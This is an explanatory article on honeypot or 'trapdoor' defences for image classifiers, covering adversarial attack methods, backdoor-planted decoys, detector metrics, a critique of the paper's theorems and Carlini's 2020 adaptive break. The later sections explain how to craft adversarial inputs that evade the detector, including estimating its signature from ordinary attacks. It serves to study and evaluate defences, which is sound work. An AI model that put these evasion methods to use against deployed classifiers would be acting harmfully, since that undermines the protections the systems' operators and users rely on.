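# Honeypot and decoy defences against adversarial attacks on classifiers

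## Adversarial attacks, honeypots and three ways to defend a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into labelled classes. A honeypot defence protects it by planting a decoy, which is a weakness meant to draw an attacker's search. Someone looking for a way to make the classifier err is likely to find the decoy first, and the defender can easily recognise an attack that uses it. Network defenders have set out decoy computers for intruders on the same principle for decades. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, presented what they believed was the first defence of this kind for neural networks. At the time, most other defences had failed against attackers who studied them.

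### How an attacker searches

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and computes one raw score, or logit, per label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the label with the highest probability is the classifier's answer.

A loss function measures how badly those probabilities fit a given label. The most common one, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the label's probability, so it is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Training changes the model's weights to reduce the loss on the correct labels. An attacker changes the input instead, and can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to decide how. This gradient has one number per pixel, which is how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, which training already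 uses, computes it with little computation.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that a small change to an image, often too small to detect, can change its label. An input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose to get this effect is an adversarial input. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a wrong label *t* in advance and solves this problem:

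minimise loss(x + δ, t) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here x is the original image, δ is the change, and ε is the most that any single pixel may change (an L∞ limit). An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so it raises the loss on the correct label instead. Some attacks limit the overall Euclidean length of the change (L2) or the number of pixels changed (L0). All three measures are rough approximations of what a person would notice, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best.

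A toy case shows one step of the search. Suppose a classifier has four pixels and two labels, "stop" and "yield". It multiplies the pixels by 2, −3, 1 and −4 and adds up the results, and a total above zero means "yield". An image with pixels 0.50, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.40 gives 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.4, which corresponds to a 40% probability of "yield", so the answer is "stop". The attacker wants "yield" and may move each pixel by at most ε = 0.05. The loss on "yield" stands at 0.91, and its gradient over the four pixels is roughly −1.20, 1.80, −0.60 and 2.40. Brightening the first and third pixels therefore lowers the loss, and so does darkening the second and fourth. The attacker ignores the sizes, keeps the signs, and moves every pixel the full 0.05 in the helpful direction:

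x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient) = (0.55, 0.15, 0.85, 0.35)

The new total is 1.10 − 0.45 + 0.85 − 1.40 = +0.10. The probability of "yield" is now 52%, the loss is down to 0.64, and the answer has flipped.

No pixel changed by more than 0.05, but the total changed by 0.5 because all four changes pushed it in the same direction. In a linear model like this one, the total shifts by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test set, has 784 pixels, so with weights of the same average size, a change of about 0.0003 per pixel would also shift the total by 0.5. They also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a full-sized image network, gave a photograph, using an ε of 0.007, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

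They also argued that this near-linear behaviour is the main reason neural networks have adversarial inputs. That explanation is in doubt, although the attack works either way. If the explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie in one region where the network acts as a single linear function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lie in different regions, with more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one.

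### The attacks by name

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the single step used in the toy case. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and repeated this for several images. The runs ended at points far apart from one another but with very similar losses. They took this as a sign that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. The result also suggests that a decoy must compete with many separate weak points around an ordinary image, all about equally good for the attacker.

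The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) drops the fixed limit and looks for the smallest change that produces the target label. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant *c* times a penalty, which is the highest logit among the other labels minus the target's logit. The setting κ controls how far the target's logit must exceed the others before the penalty stops falling. Raising κ from zero turns an adversarial input that is only just classified as the target into a high-confidence one.

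*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is an untargeted attack that also seeks the smallest change. It treats the classifier as linear around the current point, steps straight to the nearest boundary between labels, and repeats until the label changes. On the toy classifier, the straight route to the boundary has a Euclidean length of 0.073, against 0.10 for the FGSM step. But it changes the fourth pixel by 0.053, slightly over the limit of 0.05, so which attack made the smaller change depends on the measure.

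All four attacks need a useful gradient, and two other methods exist for models that don't provide one. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the input through the real model, but when it computes the gradient, it replaces the part that makes the gradient unusable with a smooth approximation. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) doesn't use the model's gradient. It shifts all the pixels slightly in a random pattern, shifts them the opposite way, compares the two outputs, and averages many such comparisons to estimate the slope. This measures the slope over the short distance between the shifted inputs, whereas a gradient measures it at a single point.

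*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's final label. It starts from an image that already has a wrong label, such as random noise, and moves along the edge of the wrongly labelled region towards the original image, rejecting every step that restores the correct label. On ResNet-50, a common image network, the median change it needed was smaller than CW's and a little larger than DeepFool's, although both of those had full access to the network. The Boundary Attack requires many queries. *ADBA* (2024) reduces the number by comparing two directions of change without first locating the exact boundary along either. An attacker who cannot inspect a model at all may compute an adversarial input on a substitute and try it on the real target. This is called a transfer attack, and it often works because models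 with different designs and training data tend to share weak points.

### Backdoors, detectors and what the attacker knows

A backdoor is a different sort of weakness because someone adds it deliberately. An attacker who can tamper with the training data stamps a small pattern, the trigger, onto a random selection of images and changes their labels to one label of the attacker's choice. The trained model still labels clean images correctly, but it gives the chosen label to almost anything that carries the trigger. In effect, the trigger is a shortcut from any input to one label, which is what a targeted attack searches for. Shan and colleagues had the defender use this technique to build decoys, which they named trapdoors.

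A decoy is of little use without a detector, which gives each input a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither rate means much without the other. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner found that two of them needed a false positive rate of 40% to catch 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. When attacks are rare, most flagged inputs can be clean even if both rates look good. For example, if 100 of 100,000 inputs are adversarial, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate flags 95 attacks and 4,995 clean inputs.

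The AUC, or area under the curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random adversarial input gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A detector with a high AUC can still miss many attacks at the low false positive rates that a real service could tolerate.

These figures mean little without a statement of what the attacker knew. Shan and colleagues distinguish three levels. A static attacker is unaware of the defence. A skilled attacker knows that the model contains trapdoors and that the detector examines the model's internal activations, but not which pattern the defender planted. An oracle attacker knows every detail of the trapdoor, including the activations that the detector looks for. All three have the model's weights. Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge, limited-knowledge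 and perfect-knowledge attackers roughly correspond to these, though their perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters and can optimise against it directly. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence.

A detector's success can depend heavily on how much the attacker knows. One of the ten detectors, by Grosse and colleagues, is a classifier with an extra label for adversarial inputs. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of attacks when the attacker did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the defended model, the attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew by only a tenth, from 2.05 to 2.26 in L2 distance.

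### Honeypots in computer security

In network security, a honeypot is a decoy computer system set up for intruders to break into. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, date the practice to the 1980s or earlier. A busy network produces huge logs in which an intruder's actions look much like everyone else's, and experts need a long time to tell them apart. A honeypot, by contrast, has no legitimate users, so any contact with it is suspect, and whatever the visitor does next shows how that attacker works. The visitor also wastes time on a machine that holds nothing of value.

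A honeypot depends on attackers mistaking it for a real system. Many run free software with default settings, which makes them easier to recognise. Morishita and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, wrote 20 signatures to detect these default responses and found more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet. Attackers' awareness of honeypots can still help the defender, because an attacker who suspects one has to spend effort checking and may hold back the most valuable techniques.

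The analogy with classifiers is good but not exact. A decoy computer is separate from the machines people use, but a decoy in a classifier is part of the same model that handles every clean input, and some clean inputs will resemble it by accident. A match with the decoy is therefore strong evidence of an attack but not proof, so false positive rates matter for these defences, though they are rarely an issue for a decoy server.

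### Patch, hide or bait

A defender who knows that a classifier has weak regions can respond in three ways. The first, patching, tries to remove them, mainly through adversarial training, in which the defender generates adversarial inputs against the current model and trains on them with their correct labels. The second, gradient masking, leaves the weak regions in place but disrupts the gradient that leads to them. The third keeps the gradient and adds a decoy, a false weak region that is easier to reach than the natural ones.

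Masking has the worst record of the three. Defensive distillation, an early and promising example, trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first. This cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to the logits. Distillation makes them very large, so softmax returns probabilities almost exactly equal to 0 or 1, and the slope falls almost to zero. They scaled the logits back down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and reached the target label on 96.4% of images. Their CW attack, which works on the logits directly, later succeeded on every image.

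The same thing happened to most of the next generation of defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on broken gradients. Some used operations that have no gradient, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded. The paper's attacks used BPDA to handle the missing gradients, averaging over many random draws to handle the randomness, and a change of variables to handle the long chains. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. Adversarial training, also among the nine, did not rely on broken gradients.

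Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reached the same conclusion using SPSA. A defence that filtered noise out of images before classification kept 75% accuracy in its standard evaluation but 0% against SPSA. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as the true worst-case loss minus the loss the attack reaches. Masking raises obscurity without changing the worst-case loss. The Boundary Attack is a clearer example because it uses no gradients, so masking them does not hinder it.

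Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of masking that testers can look for: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without access to the gradient beat attacks with it, or random guessing finds adversarial inputs that a gradient search missed. Any of these suggests that the search is getting stuck and that the weak regions are still there.

A decoy defence leaves the gradient intact so that the attacker will follow it to the decoy. But the model keeps its natural weak regions, as it does under gradient masking, and an attack that ends in one of them instead of at the decoy may go undetected.

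## Trapdoors: backdoors planted as bait in image classifiers

Shan and colleagues make their decoys by planting backdoors in their own model. For example, the owner of a traffic-sign classifier might want to stop attackers from getting other signs labelled "20 km/h limit". The owner picks a faint pattern, the trapdoor, and trains the model to output that label whenever an image contains the pattern. An attacker who later looks for a small change that gives a stop sign this label should find the trapdoor, because it works on every image and changes each one only slightly. The attack will then produce much the same activity inside the model as the trapdoor does. The owner has a record of that activity and can reject any input that matches it.

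A trapdoor is meant to add a wide new dip in the loss near every image, which a downhill search will probably enter before it finds a natural weak region. Shan and colleagues drew this dip as a hypothesis and did not measure it. They assume the attacker can read all the model's weights but has neither the training images nor the detector. If the detector leaks, the owner can retrain the model with a new trapdoor and replace the detector.

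### Planting the pattern

The pattern δ has a value for every pixel of the image, and a mask m sets how far each of those values replaces the original one. For each pixel and colour channel, the new value is:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

Where m is 0, the pixel keeps its value, and where m is 1, the pattern overwrites it completely. Shan and colleagues set m to 0 outside the pattern and to a small constant inside it, the mask ratio κ = 0.1, so the pattern makes up a tenth of the new value. On the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files, a pixel of 100 under a pattern value of 255 becomes 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 255 = 115.5. (Their list of settings has κ = 0.2 for the face-recognition model, although the text gives 0.1 throughout.)

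The trapdoor that protects a single label is a 6×6 square of random values in the bottom right corner of the image. The square covers 36 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32×32 traffic-sign image.

The pattern has to be faint because attackers look for small changes. Even so, an attacker often can't copy it exactly. In the paper's tests, four of the six attacks can change a pixel by at most 8, while the pixel in the example changed by 15.5. But those attacks can change all 1,024 pixels, and many small changes can add up to the same effect inside the model as a stronger change in one corner, so it makes sense for the detector to examine the model's internal activations rather than search the image for the pattern.

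As with any backdoor, the owner trains the model on clean images together with stamped ones relabelled to the protected label *t*. The quantity that training reduces has two parts:

loss(F(x), y) + λ · loss(F(x + Δ), t)

F is the model, y is the correct label of image x, and x + Δ stands for the same image with the trapdoor blended in. The first part of the loss keeps the model accurate on clean images and the second teaches it the shortcut, with λ setting the balance. Suppose that early in training the model gives a clean stop sign a 90% probability of "stop", for a loss of 0.11. With the trapdoor added, it gives the same sign only a 20% probability of "20 km/h limit", for a loss of 1.61. If λ is 1, nearly all of the total comes from the second part, so the next updates mostly strengthen the shortcut. Once the shortcut works, the second part is close to zero and clean accuracy has more influence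 on the updates.

Two measurements show whether the training worked: accuracy on clean images, which should match the original model's, and the trapdoor success rate, which is the share of images from other labels that the model assigns to the protected label when they carry the trapdoor. The success rate was at least 97% in all the models Shan and colleagues built.

Detection also depends on the ratio of trapdoored to clean images. On traffic signs, with fewer than about 3 trapdoored images per 100 clean ones, the model didn't learn the trapdoor and detection failed. Shan and colleagues say they used 10 per 100, or 1 per 100 for faces, but their table of settings lists 50 per 100 for every model.

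### The signature and the threshold

After training, the owner adds the trapdoor to many images from other labels and runs them through the model. For each one, the owner records g, the list of activations just before the softmax. The average of these lists is the trapdoor's signature:

S = average of g(x + Δ) over images x that the model does not already label *t*

Averaging evens out what is particular to each image, so what remains is mostly the effect of the trapdoor.

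When a new input arrives, the detector compares its activations with the signature by cosine similarity:

cos(g(x), S) = g(x) · S / (‖g(x)‖ ‖S‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the similarity depends only on their directions, and doubling every activation would leave it unchanged. For example, a model with three neurons in this layer might have the signature (1, 4, 8), which has length 9. An input with activations (2, 3, 6) has length 7, and its similarity is (2 + 12 + 48) / 63 = 0.98. An input with activations (6, 3, 2) also has length 7, but its similarity is (6 + 12 + 16) / 63 = 0.54. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector would flag the first input and accept the second.

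The owner sets the threshold by deciding how many false alarms are acceptable. For a false positive rate of 5%, the owner computes the similarity for clean images and uses the 95th percentile as the threshold.

This procedure doesn't need adversarial inputs, so the owner doesn't have to guess which attack will come, as they would with a detector trained on examples of attacks, such as the one by Grosse and colleagues. However, the 5% holds only for clean inputs like those in the collection, and a new camera or different lighting could change it. Genuine images of the protected label are probably the hardest clean inputs for this test. The model must give them the same label as the trapdoored images, so the two groups' activations are likely to have something in common.

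The detector can use any layer after the first two with little difference in results. When Shan and colleagues tested each of these layers in the traffic-sign model against the CW attack, the detection rate was above 96% at a 5% false positive rate. About 900 neurons picked at random from the later layers were also enough for detection. The model's owner can therefore keep changing which neurons the detector uses, and randomised signatures of this kind later became one of the repairs to the defence.

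### From one label to all of them

A trapdoor protects only its own label. An attacker who aims at any other label will find only the natural weak regions there, and an untargeted attack can end at whichever label is easiest. A full defence therefore needs a trapdoor for every label, and the second part of the loss becomes a sum:

loss(F(x), y) + λ · Σ loss(F(x + Δₜ), t), over every label t other than y

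Each trapdoor has its own signature and threshold. The system first classifies an input, then compares it only with the signature for the predicted label. This limits false alarms. If the detector compared every clean input with hundreds of signatures, each with a 5% false positive rate, almost every input could match at least one by accident.

The trapdoors also have to produce different activations, or their signatures would do little to distinguish attacks on one label from attacks on another. Shan and colleagues build each trapdoor from five 3×3 squares placed at random on the image, and sample the brightness of each square separately. On the larger face images, the squares are 21×21.

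They expected a network to have room for many such shortcuts, since networks can learn thousands of separate associations and often leave many neurons unused. With the shortcuts added, the traffic-sign and face models needed 30 passes through the training data instead of 20, and the other two models needed no extra passes.

### What the two theorems prove

Shan and colleagues support the design with two theorems. Both assume that adding the trapdoor to an image with another label makes the model predict the target label with probability at least 1 − μ, where μ is small.

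Under Theorem 1, if an adversarial input's activations are very similar to those of the same image with the trapdoor added (a cosine similarity close to 1), the adversarial input also gets the target label with probability at least 1 − μ. So if the trapdoor works 97% of the time, an attack that resembles it closely enough will also work at least 97% of the time.

Theorem 2 allows for an attacker whose images differ from the ones the owner used to plant the trapdoor. It measures the difference by the total variation distance ρ, the largest gap between the probabilities of the same event in the two collections. For example, if 40% of the owner's images and 45% of the attacker's are dark, ρ is at least 0.05. The guaranteed success rate of an attack that resembles the trapdoor falls to 1 − (μ + ρ), which is 92% when μ = 0.03 and ρ = 0.05.

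Both theorems show that an attack resembling the trapdoor will succeed. The defence needs the converse, that a successful attack will resemble the trapdoor, and neither theorem establishes this. An attacker's search could end in a natural weak region instead, producing a successful attack that looks nothing like the trapdoor, and both theorems would still hold.

Shan and colleagues acknowledge that trapdoors in the model are a sufficient condition for a successful attack but not a necessary one, and that their analysis does not prove attackers will always follow the trapdoors. They are less careful in their abstract, where they claim to prove analytically that trapdoors shape the attacker's computation, so that attacks end up with similar features. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the claim of an analytical proof without the limitation.

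Theorem 1 is also almost true by definition. The model computes its answer from the activations, so inputs with nearly the same activations will nearly always get the same answer, whether or not there is a trapdoor. The conclusion would be just as plausible with an ordinary photograph of a 20 km/h sign in place of the trapdoored image.

The proof has three steps, and the first two have problems:

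1. Because the trapdoor works, the proof takes the gradient at the original image x to point mainly towards x + Δ.
2. It writes the attack's activations as g(x + Δ) + γ, where γ is a small remainder that doesn't depend on x. The remainder then disappears when one takes the derivative.
3. It concludes that what held for the trapdoor also holds for the attack, with the same probability.

The first step is asserted without proof, and it is the step a defender would want proven. The model's output at one point doesn't determine its gradient at another. If the trapdoor changed the output only in a small region of input space, it would work perfectly for anyone who already knew the pattern, but the gradient would not guide a search from a clean image towards it.

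The second step treats two lists of activations as nearly equal because their cosine similarity is close to 1, but lists can have a similarity of exactly 1 and still be far apart, as (1, 4, 8) and (10, 40, 80) are. The proof also gives no reason why γ should be independent of x, although γ is the difference between two lists that both depend on x. The extra step for Theorem 2, which subtracts ρ, follows from the definition of the distance.

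Under Theorem 2, a larger and more varied set of trapdoored images raises the guaranteed success rate of attacks that already resemble the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues conclude that such a set will catch more attackers. That may well be true, and the failed detection with too few trapdoored images is some evidence for it. But the theorem gives no reason to expect more attacks to resemble the trapdoor, so experiments have to test whether they do.

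### Tests against attackers unaware of the defence

The main experiments used four image collections:

- **MNIST** has handwritten digits and 10 labels.
- **GTSRB** has German traffic signs and 43 labels.
- **CIFAR-10** has small colour photographs and 10 labels.
- **YouTube Face** has faces of 1,283 people taken from videos, with one label per person.

The models ranged from a four-layer network for the digits to a ResNet-50 with more than 25 million weights for the faces.

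Shan and colleagues ran six targeted attacks on each model: FGSM, PGD, CW, BPDA, SPSA and ElasticNet. ElasticNet extends CW by also penalising the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels, which favours changing fewer of them. All the attacks came from static attackers, so the detection rates below apply only to that kind of attacker.

The six attacks are less varied than they seem. Shan and colleagues call BPDA the strongest known attack, but they ran it on top of PGD, with the same limit, step size and number of steps. A trapdoored model leaves its gradients intact, so BPDA has nothing to get around and should do little more than PGD. The detection rates for the two are almost the same.

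With the detector switched off, nearly all the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, about as often as on the original models. All the protection therefore comes from the detector, since the trapdoors themselves don't make the model harder to fool.

In the first experiment, each model had a trapdoor for one label. Shan and colleagues repeated it for every label, or for 100 randomly chosen people in the face dataset, and averaged the results. At a false positive rate of 5%, the lowest detection rate was 93.8%, for SPSA on traffic signs, and the detector caught every attack in more than half of the 24 combinations of attack and dataset. At a false positive rate of 2%, the detection rate stayed above 89%. The AUC was about 0.98 or higher throughout.

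The second experiment protected every label at once. The lowest detection rate was 94.0% at 5% false positives (for CW and ElasticNet on CIFAR-10) and 88.3% at 2%. The best evidence that the method can handle many labels comes from the face model, which held 1,283 trapdoors that each still worked at least 97% of the time.

In Shan and colleagues' results, the detection rate averaged over the six attacks was slightly lower with all labels protected than with one. It fell by 0.8 percentage points for faces, 1.1 for traffic signs and nearly 1.5 for CIFAR-10, which has only ten labels. They write that the drop was more visible for faces, although the average drop was smallest there, and they suggest that large numbers of trapdoors begin to interfere with each other. The trapdoors may still interfere, but the number of labels doesn't explain the differences between these datasets.

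Planting all the trapdoors cost little accuracy on clean images:

| Dataset | Original model | With a trapdoor for every label |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| GTSRB | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 86.9% |
| YouTube Face | 99.4% | 98.8% |

Shan and colleagues report a drop in accuracy of at most 1.04%, but the face model's errors doubled, from 6 per 1,000 images to 12. The detector has a larger effect. At a 5% false positive rate, it rejects 50 of every 1,000 clean images, including many that the model labelled correctly.

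Other researchers have confirmed that the defence catches ordinary attacks. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) ran plain FGSM against the original CIFAR-10 model. The attack cut accuracy from 87% to 6%, but the detector separated the adversarial inputs from clean ones with an AUC of 0.994. He, Zhu and colleagues, in *Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense*, also accept that trapdoors work against the attacks that existed at the time.

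Both groups later defeated the defence with attacks designed for it. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) had already reduced the basic version's detection rate to 0%. The high figures in this section therefore don't measure how well the defence would work against an attacker who has read about it.

### Comparison with earlier detectors

Shan and colleagues ran the same attacks against three older detectors. Feature Squeezing smooths the image and checks whether the model's answer changes much, since smoothing often removes a small adversarial change. MagNet has one component that flags suspicious inputs and another that tries to turn adversarial inputs back into clean ones. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how many independent directions the activations vary in around an input, which often differs for adversarial inputs.

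| Detector | False positive rate | Average detection rate, by dataset | Lowest single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Squeezing | 5% | 78–97% | 33% (FGSM, CIFAR-10) |
| MagNet | 4.7–7.9% | 93–95% | 82% (ElasticNet, CIFAR-10) |
| LID | 5% | 85–92% | 67% (BPDA, GTSRB) |
| Trapdoors | 5% | 97–98% | 94% (several) |

Trapdoors had the highest average on every dataset, though other detectors did better against particular attacks. Feature Squeezing caught every CW attack on CIFAR-10, where trapdoors caught 94%. The main advantage of trapdoors was consistency, because each older detector did much worse on at least one attack than on the others. The comparison also slightly favours MagNet, which had a higher false positive rate than the other detectors on three of the four datasets.

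Two of the paper's published numbers need correcting. It gives Feature Squeezing an average of 90% on traffic signs, but the six Feature Squeezing results there average 80%. The text gives LID's lowest detection rate as 72%, but the table includes a result of 67%.

A bigger limitation of the comparison is that every detector faced attackers who knew nothing about that detector. Other researchers had already broken MagNet with adaptive attacks, and LID had failed against high-confidence adversarial inputs, which trapdoors do catch. Good scores against static attackers had not protected those detectors, so the trapdoors' better score is weak evidence that they would last longer.

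### What a 5% false positive rate means in use

Bryniarski and colleagues note that many earlier detector papers also used a false positive rate of 5%. This rate is convenient for comparing methods, but it would be impractical for a service that handles many inputs and few attacks.

Suppose a service receives a million images, of which 100 are adversarial. A detector that catches 97% of attacks, close to the average for trapdoors, flags 97 of them. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 clean images, or 49,995, so only about one alarm in 500 is real. Moving the threshold to a 2% false positive rate reduces the false alarms to 19,998. In the worst case in the paper, the detector then catches only 88 of the attacks, and about one alarm in 230 is real.

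For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%, or one clean image in 10,000. Neither the experiments nor a high AUC can show how many attacks the detector would catch at that rate. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have 10,000 test images each, so the threshold would depend on a single image. The face collection has about 64,000, which would leave only six above the threshold.

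How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens after one. At a staffed entrance with a face scanner, a guard can check the one visitor in 20 whom the system stops. A website with a million uploads a day would need people to check 50,000 of them, or a second automatic test that is much more precise than the first.

Counting alarms per user may help, since someone who submits ten adversarial images will probably set off nearly ten alarms, and most honest users will set off none or one. But false alarms may not be spread evenly. If one person's face produces activations close to a signature, the scanner could stop that person every day. And an attacker who has the model's weights can prepare the attack elsewhere and submit only one image.

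## How the trapdoor defence was broken, and the repairs tried

An attacker who knows that a model contains trapdoors might remove them from a copy of the model, or search more cautiously for adversarial inputs. Shan and colleagues found that neither helps much. In September 2020 Nicholas Carlini reported that the detection rate fell to zero when he searched directly for adversarial inputs that the detector would not match with a trapdoor.

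### Countermeasures that failed

Since trapdoors are backdoors, an attacker can try existing tools for removing them. Pruning deletes neurons that contribute little on clean images, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. The attacker would prune a copy of the model, compute adversarial inputs on the copy, and use them against the original. Shan and colleagues tried this on all four datasets with their six attacks. Pruning lowered accuracy on clean images by more than 32%, and fewer than 5% of the attacks worked on the original model. A transfer attack needs two models with similar boundaries between labels, and pruning had moved those boundaries. Unlearning, a more precise way to remove the trapdoor, had the same problem.

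Neural Cleanse looks for backdoors by searching, for each label, for a small pattern that makes the model give any image that label. It flags a label if its pattern is much smaller than the others. This requires most labels to be normal, and according to its designers, it fails when more than 36% of labels have backdoors, which is more than 15 of the 43 in the traffic-sign model. A fully defended model has a trapdoor for every label, so no label stands out, and Neural Cleanse missed every trapdoor in all four models.

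That result provides little evidence about a model with a trapdoor for only one label, where the protected label would differ from the others. It also does little to hinder an attacker who assumes that every label has a trapdoor.

An attacker without a model's weights can send the model made-up inputs, record its answers and train a substitute on the resulting pairs. Shan and colleagues did this with a traffic-sign model that had one trapdoor. The substitute learned the trapdoor too, and the detector caught more than 95% of the attacks computed on the substitute, at a 5% false positive rate. The researchers argue that training a useful substitute requires queries close to the boundaries between labels, and that the answers to those queries also carry information about the trapdoor.

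Two other countermeasures changed the attacker's search, not the model. One used a low learning rate, so that the search would take smaller steps and might find a natural weak region that larger steps would miss. Shan and colleagues found it largely ineffective, probably because small steps still follow the loss downwards and, if the trapdoor creates the widest dip in the loss nearby, lead into the same dip more slowly.

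The other set a minimum size for the change. A trapdoor offers a small change that works, so an attacker might avoid it by looking only for larger ones. In the CW attack, this means replacing the size of the change in the objective with

max(size − R, 0)

so that the attacker gains nothing by making the change smaller than R. On the traffic-sign model, Shan and colleagues raised R from zero to infinity, which removes the penalty on size altogether. The detection rate dropped by only 9.7%, while the changes became more than ten times as large in L2 distance.

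The attacker in this test still wanted only the target label, and the trapdoor remained an easy way to get it, however large the change. Raising an attack's confidence setting can even make it easier to detect. When Shan and colleagues raised the setting of the CW attack from 0 to 50, the older detector LID caught fewer than 2% of the attacks. The trapdoor detector caught 97% to 100% at settings from 0 to 100, and every attack above 80. Shan and colleagues suggest that a high-confidence attack is less likely to stop in a shallow local minimum before it reaches the trapdoor.

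None of these countermeasures gave the attacker any reason to prefer an input that looked unlike the trapdoor.

### The break of September 2020

Shan and colleagues first published their paper in April 2019, and the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) accepted a later version for its 2020 meeting. After the acceptance, Carlini offered to test the defence with stronger attacks. They shared their source code and worked with him on the attacks while preparing the final text. That text, dated 28 September 2020, describes two attacks that he proposed and two possible repairs. Carlini also published a short note on the break.

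*Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020) shows the whole session of about two and a half hours, starting from Carlini's first look at the code, which included a trained CIFAR-10 model with its trapdoors. He spent the first 44 minutes setting up and checking that an ordinary attack gave the results in the trapdoor paper. By minute 72 he had reduced the detector's AUC to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. It was 0.25 after 116 minutes and 0.017 after 142.

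Carlini's note reports a final detection rate of 0% and an AUC of 0.02. He kept to the distortion limits of the original experiments, so avoiding the trapdoor did not require a larger change to the image.

An AUC so far below 0.5 means that the detector nearly always rated the adversarial inputs as less suspicious than clean images, because the attack had pushed them further from the trapdoor's signature than clean images usually are. The defender could reverse the detector to flag inputs that resemble the signature too little, which would give an AUC of 0.98 on these inputs. But ordinary attacks, which resemble the signature closely, would then get through. A detector that flagged both extremes would catch both kinds of attack, until attackers learned to make inputs about as similar to the signature as a typical clean image is.

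Carlini concluded from the session that people greatly overestimate how hard it is to break published defences, and that the work is often "purely mechanical".

### Why the trapdoor could be avoided

An attack on a model with a detector succeeds only if it meets two conditions:

F(x′) = t, and cos(g(x′), S) is below the threshold

As before, g(x′) is the list of activations and S is the trapdoor's signature. The six attacks in Shan and colleagues' main tests were designed to meet only the first condition, while Carlini tried to meet both at once.

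The two conditions can conflict, but an input can meet both. Suppose the earlier three-neuron model, with signature (1, 4, 8) and threshold 0.8, gives the protected label whenever its activations add up to more than 10. An input with activations (2, 3, 6) totals 11 and gets the label, but its similarity to the signature is 0.98, so the detector flags it. An input with activations (6, 3, 2) also totals 11 and gets the label, but its similarity is only 0.54, so it passes. This is possible because the label depends only on the total, and many combinations of activations give the same total. A real network has hundreds of neurons in such a layer, which allows even more combinations.

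Shan and colleagues' amended paper describes two attacks on this principle. In the oracle signature attack, the attacker already knows the signature and looks for an input that gets the target label but whose activations stay far from it. In the trapdoor vault attack, the attacker must first estimate the signature by running ordinary attacks on the model. Most of these end at the trapdoor, so their activations share the trapdoor's effect. The attacker can average over many of them, just as the owner averaged over stamped images, without learning what the planted pattern looks like.

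This is a problem for decoys in general, because bait has to be easy to find, which also makes it easy to study. The detector caught nearly all the ordinary attacks in the main tests, so an attacker who runs 100 of them gets more than 90 good examples of what it detects. A weaker trapdoor that caught only half of the attacks would give the attacker a less reliable estimate, but the other half would escape detection without any special effort.

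The argument holds only if the attacker suspects a decoy and can observe the model's activations. An attacker unaware of the defence would still fall for it. There must also be another way to reach the target label within the permitted change, since knowing the trapdoor's signature would not have helped if the trapdoor had been the only route. Mądry and colleagues' runs from random starting points ended far apart at very similar losses, which already suggested that there are usually many routes, and Carlini's result is more direct evidence of this.

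*The Adversarial Mind*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Carlini, discusses how defences usually work by reshaping the loss. A trapdoor does this openly, but it reshapes only the loss on the target label. Once the attacker adds a penalty for resembling the trapdoor's signature, inputs near the trapdoor no longer have a low total loss.

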